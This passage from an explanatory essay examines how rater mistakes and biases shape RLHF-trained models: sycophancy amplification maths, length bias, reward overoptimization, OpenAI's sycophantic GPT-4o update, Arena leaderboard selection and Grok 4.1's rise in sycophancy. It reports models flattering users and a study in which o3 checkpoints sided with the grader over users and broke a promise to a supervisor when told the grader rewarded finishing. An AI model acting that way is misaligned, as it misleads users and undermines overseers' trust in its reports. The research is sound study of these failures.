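Pay, training and supervision can reduce careless mistakes, but they can't help a rater find a flaw that no one can detect. The best way to prevent careless mistakes depends on how many ratings the developer needs. Several experts could check every item in a small set, while a very large set would need cheaper checks on samples. The researcher thought developers would probably accept spending more than 1% of their training costs on this work. RLHF projects then used on the order of thousands of hours of human rating, and that budget would pay for over a hundred times as much.

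A critic objected that perfect ratings are not a real solution, because developers must work with data they can actually obtain. Good behaviour on the training data also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new situations. The critic wanted researchers to design the data and the model together, based on a theory of how the model will learn, and hoped that a few hundred hours of human feedback would then be enough. The first researcher agreed that good data doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new situations, but replied that leading proposals such as debate would fail without good data.

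The objection shows that data quality can't be the whole problem, but this is consistent with the original argument. The errors in expert-written tests support its narrower point about mundane mistakes. Of the wording faults that Zhai and colleagues found in revised questions, 40% in mathematics, 57% in chemistry and 95% in computer science were errors in notation, formatting or terminology. Careful proofreading could have caught many of these before anyone used the exam.

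### Models that point out flaws

The main proposal for work that people can't easily check alone is to have another model look for flaws and let the rater verify them. A specific criticism is often quicker to check than a whole answer. If a model points to the paragraph that contradicts an answer, the rater can read that paragraph instead of 3,750 words.

False alarms reduce the saving. The fact-checker that Farrow and colleagues tested caught 78% of clinical errors in medical answers but also flagged 55% of the original answers. If 10 of every 100 answers contained such an error, it would flag about 57 answers, including 8 of those 10, and miss the other 2. A rater could skip the 43 unflagged answers but would spend most of the remaining time on flags that don't lead to one of these errors.

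The SWE-Bench Pro audit provides newer evidence, from stronger models. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, then ran the tests and inspected the code for each task several times, and a researcher used their summaries to judge 200 tasks faulty. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review marked 249 as faulty.

If the engineers were right, the agents and the researcher missed at least 49 faulty tasks. They were especially likely to overlook incomplete tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1%. False alarms seem to have been rare, since OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. But the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have brought their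 verdicts closer to it. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed.

This audit also tested a fairly favourable case, because the agents could run code and compare it with a reference solution. It doesn't show whether a model can help people judge a stronger model's work when no such solution exists. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping raters has not tested whether the help works on misleading errors. They tried a different aid, a detector based on a model's internal activity. This kind of detector was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model.

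Models can also help find mistakes in the experts' own work. On the exam questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, GPT-5.2 had often been confident in answers that were wrong according to the original key. After the revisions, its calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on a 100-point scale. A developer could ask experts to recheck any question on which several strong models confidently give the same answer and the key has a different one. Experts should also recheck some questions at random, because the first check would miss mistakes that the models share with the key.

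## What training does with biased ratings

Even careful experts make mistakes, so every developer trains on some wrong ratings. The evidence suggests that random errors mostly weaken what a model learns, while a bias that raters share becomes part of what it learns and can grow stronger. People who buy cheap ratings in bulk expect the model to learn what thousands of preference pairs have in common and ignore the scattered mistakes. Critics reply that training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model.

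### From raters' choices to a reward gap

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces sycophancy from raters' choices to the trained model. It considers prompts in which the user states or implies something false, so an answer can either agree with the user or correct the mistake.

Reward models use the logistic function to turn the gap between two answers' rewards into the probability P that raters prefer the first, a link known as the Bradley–Terry model. Working backwards from P gives the reward gap that a set of preferences implies:

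r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time and the correction 45%. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, in favour of agreement. Buying more ratings helps the model learn this gap more reliably but doesn't shrink it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise expect reward models to learn a consistent shift in raters' choices toward certain wording.

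The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections. To predict what the reward model will learn, a developer should average ln(P / (1 − P)) over the pairs, where P is the probability that the agreeing answer wins, instead of counting wins.

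Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may believe any mistake the prompt contains. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge replies to their own messages, seem to favour agreement more than paid raters do, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it.

### How optimization enlarges the gap

In reinforcement learning, the developer looks for the model that maximizes:

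average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A higher β weakens the penalty on this divergence, so training optimizes more strongly for reward. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

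Suppose the starting model endorses false claims 30% of the time, and raters favor agreement only slightly, by 55 to 45, which gives it the reward advantage of 0.2 from the example above. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, so the trained model endorses false claims 54% of the time. At β = 10, it multiplies the odds by about 7.4, raising the figure to 76%.

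This example assumes that agreeing and correcting answers are alike in every other way that affects reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result for any behaviour:

change in the behaviour's rate = covariance of the behaviour with e^(βr) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. For a yes/no behaviour such as endorsing a false claim, the rate rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than corrections. The change also depends on how often the model already agrees. If it endorses false claims 1% of the time, training at β = 10 raises this to about 7%, so a model that starts out confident in the facts is much less likely to endorse false claims after training.

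When optimization is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the few answers with the highest rewards, which can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 5% of corrections have a reward of 3 and the rest have 0. Starting from 30%, the rate of agreement rises to 37% at β = 1 but falls to 13% at β = 2, where the corrections with a reward of 3 get most of the weight. A few flattering answers with very high rewards could instead increase agreement, so a developer can't rely on the average reward alone.

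### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions from factual tests, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, with signs of the user's opinion added. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

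On about 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. These reward models therefore did not favour agreement on most prompts, where optimization should make the model more truthful.

The researchers checked this prediction with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimization. Increasing N made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. In a separate comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

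The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more confident answers, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Developers of commercial models often use much larger reward models, which might detect mistakes better, although size made little difference among these three.

### Random errors in the labels

Random errors have a different effect. Suppose raters choose the better answer 70% of the time, but a software fault reverses 20% of their choices at random. The better answer will then win 62% of the recorded choices (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but the better answer still gets the higher reward. Given enough data, the developer could make up for the smaller gap by optimizing more strongly. The gap disappears only if the fault reverses half the choices.

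In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested the effect of rating errors by adding them at known rates. They used a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the source of correct preferences, then made between 5% and 50% of its choices wrong. They then used direct preference optimization to train a much smaller model on these preferences to summarize Reddit posts and continue conversations, and measured how often it beat the starting model.

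Up to an error rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made the model slightly worse when the labels were completely random. The researchers tried three kinds of error, including one that was more common when the two answers were close in quality, and all three did similar harm. None of the three consistently favoured a feature such as length or flattery.

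Other experiments mostly find a gradual decline too. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the share of reversed labels from 10% to 30% lowered a trained model's win rate from 83.0% to 79.6%. The drop was larger in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), where accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 63.6% with no added errors to 55.2% with 40% of labels reversed. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about three-fifths of its margin over chance.

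*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on a standard test was 80.4% when 25% of its training labels were random, and 72.2% when 75% were. Shifting every rating by the same amount did little harm, presumably because reward models learn from differences between answers. A rater who is equally generous to every answer does much less harm than one who is generous only to flattering answers.

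Two papers studied how errors in rewards for correct answers affect training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model stayed within one point of the score it reached with error-free rewards when up to 20% of rewards were wrong, lost 2.0 points at 30%, and did much worse at 40% and above. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the training data rose, with no safe level.

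The two papers' results are closer than their titles suggest. In the second paper, making every answer wrong lowered accuracy by 8.6% to 11.4%, depending on the test. If the decline were linear, a 30% error rate would lower it by about 3%. The first paper's estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small loss, because the 95% interval at a 20% error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

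Such errors can change what training favours, depending on which answers they affect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes them by how often wrong answers earn a reward and how often correct answers don't. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% rewards correct answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, so correct answers still have a clear advantage. But if the judge passes 95% of wrong answers that sound confident, it rewards those answers more often than correct ones, and training will favour them even if they are too rare at first to affect the judge's overall accuracy.

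*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowd workers' choices, are wrong, and notes that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Errors concentrated on one kind of prompt could mislead a model on those prompts even when the overall error rate is tolerable. Experiments that reverse labels at random therefore tend to understate the harm from real rating errors.

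### When a reward model stops being a good guide

Strong optimization can make a model worse even if every rating is right. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer, so its labels for pairs of answers contained no errors. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and then optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores.

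True quality rose at first and then fell, while the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising. For best-of-N selection, true quality followed this formula:

true quality = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve that fell more slowly.

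Because the labels had no errors, the decline must have come from what the smaller reward models failed to learn. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, so buying more ratings can reduce this problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing.

Simple random noise in the scores can't explain the decline either. If each score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores are still better on average. The real share of the improvement is:

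variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the improvement in scores is real. The model improves less than its scores do, but it doesn't get worse. A decline requires something else, such as scores that are much too high for certain unusual answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the allowed KL divergence, K. The gain is roughly proportional to:

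√(the smaller of ln M and K)

They derived this for an idealized case and tested how the gain depends on M using reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41% under this formula. A slightly different formula fitted some of the tests equally well, so the exact rate is uncertain, but extra comparisons clearly bring diminishing gains. A model supplied the preferences in these tests too, so they don't show what happens when raters share a bias.

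### From slightly longer answers to much longer ones

The preference for longer answers is an example from real human ratings. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the comparisons OpenAI had collected for WebGPT. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, close to the 55% in the sycophancy example.

The reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. After reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Between answers of similar length from before and after training, the improvement in reward was only 2% as large, so almost all of the improvement came from writing longer answers.

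Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost the same as the 58% for the model trained on ratings. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers, so the win rates don't show that either model improved much.

The reward model seems to have relied on length because length was the easiest pattern to learn. It made little progress on most pairs, and the pairs it was most confident about were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. When it was confident but wrong, it had usually chosen the longer answer. A weak bias in the ratings can therefore become a strong one in the reward model if the better reasons for raters' choices are harder to learn.

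The effect was weaker on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where about half of the improvement in reward remained after controlling for length. The starting model's answers to those questions were already close to the maximum length, so they had less room to grow.

### Models that side with the grader

A model might also learn to predict which outputs will score highly and produce those, even when it has learned that users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because the grader, the system that scores outputs during training, usually rewards what developers want.

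In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader or users by changing what the models believed each preferred. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded one style of code and that users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its documents said the grader rewarded, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

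On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership. The results changed much less during training when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

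| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty earned a reward, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who saw only the 9% figure would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy.

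These results come from one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Unlike OpenAI's released models, these versions did not go through safety training. The invented documents could have influenced the models in unintended ways, although when the researchers tried the method on models trained to please a known party, it correctly identified that party on a set of short programming tasks. The experiment did not test whether biased human ratings cause this behaviour. If they do, removing one bias from the ratings may not be enough, because the model could learn another way to please the rater.

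### Weaker optimization, mixed rewards and penalties

Developers can limit the damage by optimizing less. Suppose raters prefer clear answers 70% to 30%, as well as preferring agreement 55% to 45%, and the starting model writes clearly 30% of the time. If the two features don't affect each other, the formula gives these results:

| β | Clear answers | False claims endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
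| 1 | 50% | 34% |
| 2 | 70% | 39% |
| 5 | 97% | 54% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 76% |

Raters' strong preference for clarity takes effect faster than their weak preference for agreement. Beyond β = 5, clarity can hardly improve, so further optimization mostly adds sycophancy. Stopping early keeps most of the benefit, but the developer needs some measure other than the reward model's score to know when to stop.

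In the 2022 experiments on over-optimization, a stronger KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the best result. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty and cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the new model won only 45% of comparisons with the original one. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that a stronger penalty did not help against random errors and sometimes made results worse. This makes sense if random errors already weaken training.

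Developers can also combine several rewards. Suppose a fact-checker scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement, and the developer averages its scores with those of the biased reward model. Corrections then score 0.05 higher overall, and at β = 10 the model endorses false claims 21% of the time instead of 76%. But in a personal dispute that the fact-checker can't judge, agreement still scores 0.1 higher, and the model agrees with the user 54% of the time. A new signal can also add a bias, as OpenAI suspected users' thumbs-up clicks had done in its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025.

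A developer that knows about a bias can try to remove it from the training data or penalize it. Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference pairs so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. On the Stack Exchange questions, the average answer shrank from 257 tokens to 148, and the new model won 57% of comparisons with the original. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on both datasets.

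Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on answers that endorse false claims. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. They prove that, of all the models no more sycophantic than before training, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model that ordinary training would produce. In the 55/45 example, the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the reward gap and keeps the sycophancy rate at 30%. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy the model had before training.

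They did not train a model with this penalty, so its effect on the quality of other answers is unknown. The penalty also requires a detector that identifies when a user is wrong and when an answer endorses the mistake. If the detector flags true claims as false, training will discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

Training can also reinforce whatever the detector misses. Suppose it misses a fifth of sycophantic answers because they mislead through selective emphasis instead of open agreement. The missed answers make up 6% of the starting model's answers to false claims and keep their full reward. At β = 10, their share rises to 32%, and the model endorses false claims about half the time despite the penalty.

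## How biased ratings affect which model is released

A developer can still prevent harm from biased training by not releasing the model, but the raters in the final test may have the same bias. Suppose a developer releases a new version whenever it wins more than 50% of comparisons with the old one. The new version is slightly worse and would win 48% with unbiased raters. It also flatters users more, and raters' liking for flattery adds 4 percentage points, so the developer can expect to measure a win rate of 52%.

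With 400 ratings, the measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. The 50% threshold is 0.8 standard errors below the expected result, so the worse version passes about 79% of the time. With 10,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the worse version almost always passes.

| Ratings | Passes, unbiased raters | Passes, biased raters | Passes, biased raters, if the lead must be statistically significant |
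|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 66% | 6% |
| 400 | 21% | 79% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 24% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 98% | 52% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Buying more ratings improves the decision about which model to release if the raters are unbiased, but worsens it if they are biased. Requiring a new model to have a statistically significant lead before release helps only while the sample is small, and it would also block many real improvements.

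The bias changes the decision here because the true gap is small. A version that truly wins 60% of comparisons would pass with or without the extra 4 points. Biased ratings are therefore most likely to change decisions about small, routine updates.

Biased ratings can also block good updates. A version with a true win rate of 52% but less flattering answers would have an expected score of 48%, and with 400 ratings it would fail about 79% of the time. This mistake is harder to notice because users never see the rejected version.

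### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of the changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

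The model did well on OpenAI's fixed evaluation sets, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it. The company chose the good evaluation and A/B results over a few testers' impressions and launched the update.

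The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw that something was wrong by Sunday, April 27, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the problem to the company's focus on "short-term feedback".

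The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it used the same source of ratings as the training. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether users click because an answer is useful or because it flatters them. The expert testers were the closest thing to an independent check, but they had no sycophancy score to compare with the A/B results. It is uncertain how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

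Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the same decision for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to The Decoder's summary of their findings, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, OpenAI staff called the new version "HH", and it won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it anyway. This conflicts with OpenAI's account, in which the testers' concerns were vaguer. In both accounts, favourable data from users outweighed the doubts of staff.

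### Whether OpenAI's changes held

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems such as deception or poor personality, even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

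OpenAI also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This could help if the company asks people later whether the model's advice worked out. Counting return visits would not be enough, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic model.

Later evidence mostly concerns OpenAI's incentives rather than its tests. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT's tone warmer again in October 2025 because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. That month, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

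The commercial pressure behind the April decision clearly remained, but a warm tone is not sycophancy, and a growth target doesn't prove that OpenAI abandoned its new checks. Better evidence of whether it kept them would be sycophancy scores for successive releases, or a case in which OpenAI held back a version that users preferred.

### Publishing the best of 27 variants

Public leaderboards can also affect releases, because developers use them to choose between versions and to advertise the winner. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million comparisons from the site.

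"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no academic laboratories testing models privately in that period.

Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score would be about two standard errors above the truth on average, just by chance, so the developer would publish a score about 20 points too high. On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

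The size of the effect depends on the number of votes. For evenly matched models with no ties, a score's standard error is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. The table shows how far the highest score would exceed its true value, on average, if all the variants were equally good.

| Votes per variant | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
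| 1,000 | 6 points | 17 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 4 points | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 5 points | 7 points | 8 points |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

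### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the difference between the identical copies' scores was statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. This is correct, as each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. The criticism still holds, because a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from the noise. With margins this wide, reporting only the higher of two identical copies' scores raises the result by about 6 points on average.

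The operators have a stronger case about the size of the effect. They estimate that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues give larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in their summary of the findings, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their description of the simulation.

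With 3,000 votes per variant, noise alone would add only about 12 points to the score of the best of 20 variants. A gain of 50 points would therefore have to come mostly from real differences between them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, argues that such differences are not a problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. It also says that noise fades as new visitors vote on the published model.

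Fresh votes on the winning variant correct for random error but not for bias. Suppose the scores of 27 variants vary with true quality (standard deviation 10 points), appeal to voters' biases, such as a liking for length or flattery (10 points), and noise (6 points). The winner will score about 31 points above the average variant, with 13 points from quality, 13 from bias and 5 from noise. Fresh votes will remove the 5 points from noise, but the 13 from bias will remain.

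### Training on voters' prompts

Developers also receive data from the site when visitors use their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. Testing more variants brings in more data. When the researchers went from testing one variant to testing three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

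This data is useful partly because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts the researchers received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much Arena data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The researchers also tested each copy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

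| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed test judged by a model, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much when humans vote. This is a fair objection, although Singh and colleagues note that models' scores on Arena-Hard correlate closely with the human leaderboard.

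The gain may also be genuine. Arena's prompts come from real people, and a model trained on such prompts may answer them better, which MMLU's multiple-choice questions wouldn't show. But users of a medical or legal product ask different questions, so a developer choosing a model for them should not assume that the leaderboard gain will carry over.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and strictly limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. LMArena has instead mainly addressed the noise in the scores. Under its May 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the site marked the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in (LMArena, 2025).

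Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena marks the score of every privately tested model as preliminary after release until the model has "enough" fresh votes. The policy covers more models but no longer specifies how many votes are enough. If the final score uses only fresh votes, the advantage from lucky early votes should disappear. If it combines old and new votes, the advantage will shrink gradually.

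Arena still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately, so a visitor to the leaderboard can't tell whether a model is the developer's only attempt or the best of 27. Arena also shares conversation data with developers to help them improve unreleased models. Two other changes are clearer improvements. Arena now lists the models it has retired, and a developer that releases a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

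Both sides have a financial interest in this dispute. Several of the paper's researchers, including Singh, work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed one of its models. Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. The Next Web (2026) reports that annualized revenue from this business reached $30 million by December 2025 and had more than tripled by June 2026. Each side's strongest points are those an outsider can check, such as the arithmetic of picking the best score. In its reply, LMArena disputed the size of the effect but not the count of 27 variants.

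Arena no longer relies only on votes. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes its move into measuring factual accuracy and how well models carry out tasks. In October 2026, Arena also introduced an Alignment Index, intended to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

### A/B tests as a form of training

Some people argue that A/B testing should count as training. Reinforcement learning favours outputs that score well, and A/B testing does much the same with whole updates, since the developer keeps those that pass a test based on users' behaviour. Repeating this many times selects for whatever the test measures, even if nobody intended any particular update to change it.

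Many A/B tests measure whether users return, because this is easy to count and closely tied to revenue. A model can bring users back by being more useful, but also by agreeing with them, ending every answer with another question, not admitting when it doesn't know something, or encouraging emotional attachment. It might also recommend the developer's paid plan when a competitor offers the same feature for free.

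The effect of selection depends on what kinds of update are available. Suppose each candidate update changes users' preference for the model through both usefulness and flattery. The two changes are independent, follow a normal distribution and average zero across all candidates. If the developer releases every update that users prefer overall, the average gain from usefulness among released updates is:

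0.8 × variance from usefulness / standard deviation of the total change

The same formula gives the gain from flattery, with the variance from flattery in the numerator. If usefulness varies with a standard deviation of 2 points and flattery with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average released update adds 1.4 points through usefulness and 0.4 through flattery. For most users, the added usefulness is worth the added flattery. But if useful improvements become harder to find, and the standard deviation of usefulness falls to 0.5 points, the average released update adds 0.2 points through usefulness and 0.7 through flattery.

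Small losses can also add up. Suppose a developer releases ten versions in a row, each of which truly wins 48% of comparisons with the one before but wins 52% when biased raters judge. If the gaps add up as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the tenth version would truly win only 31% of comparisons with the original, although biased raters would prefer it 69% of the time.

The main objection is that A/B testing is a weak form of training. Each test gives only a yes or a no, while reinforcement learning uses many thousands of scores. Developers also design their updates for a purpose and can reject one for reasons the test doesn't measure. A supporter of the argument agrees that A/B testing has probably not shaped models much so far, but expects it to matter more as companies test more updates.

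In the GPT-4o case, training on users' clicks probably did more than the A/B test to make the model sycophantic. The test mattered because it favoured the change instead of stopping it. Developers could guard against this by directly measuring the unwanted ways a model keeps people using it, for instance by counting how often it asks a needless follow-up question.

### Grok 4.1

Preference and sycophancy rose together in a release from xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Between November 1 and 14, 2025, xAI gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons. *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that people preferred the new model to the one then in use 64.78% of the time. Grok 4.1 also took the top two places on Arena's text leaderboard, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

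xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published on the day of the full release, gives results for sycophancy and dishonesty. The sycophancy test, which comes from Sharma and colleagues' work, asks questions that include a wrong suggestion. In one example, the user asks for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate and adds, "I think the answer is Nitrogen". The dishonesty test measures how often the model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie.

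| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonesty | 43% | 49% | 46% |

Sycophancy rose about threefold, and dishonesty rose less. With 1,000 questions, a 6-point increase is probably real, but a 3-point increase could be due to chance.

Users may have preferred Grok 4.1 for reasons other than its sycophancy. xAI had also worked on its style and personality, and reports that it made fewer factual errors when people asked for information. Biased human ratings may not have caused the sycophancy either, since xAI used other models to score style and personality in training. xAI had also trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic, so its rate of sycophancy might otherwise have been even higher. xAI doesn't name the model that users compared with Grok 4.1, so it may not have been the version of Grok 4 in the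 table.

Even so, a developer who looked only at the win rate would have missed the increase in sycophancy. xAI measured the increase and released the model anyway. Its later *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which a model judges how severe unwanted behaviours, including sycophancy, are and xAI reduces the reward accordingly during training.

### Whether following users' preferences is a mistake

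A rater bias of a few points could not explain Grok 4.1's win rate, because subtracting 4 points would still leave it at about 61%. If most users really prefer a model, a developer needs a good reason to release a different one.

For many features of an answer, there is no correct choice apart from what users prefer. People know whether they want short answers, jokes or a formal tone, and a company that ignores them in favour of its experts' taste makes a worse product. On these questions, users' votes have the kind of authority that Coyne describes, and users who disagree with the developer are not making an error. In the example at the start of this section, if "better" means whatever users prefer when they vote, the new version truly wins 52% of comparisons and should pass.

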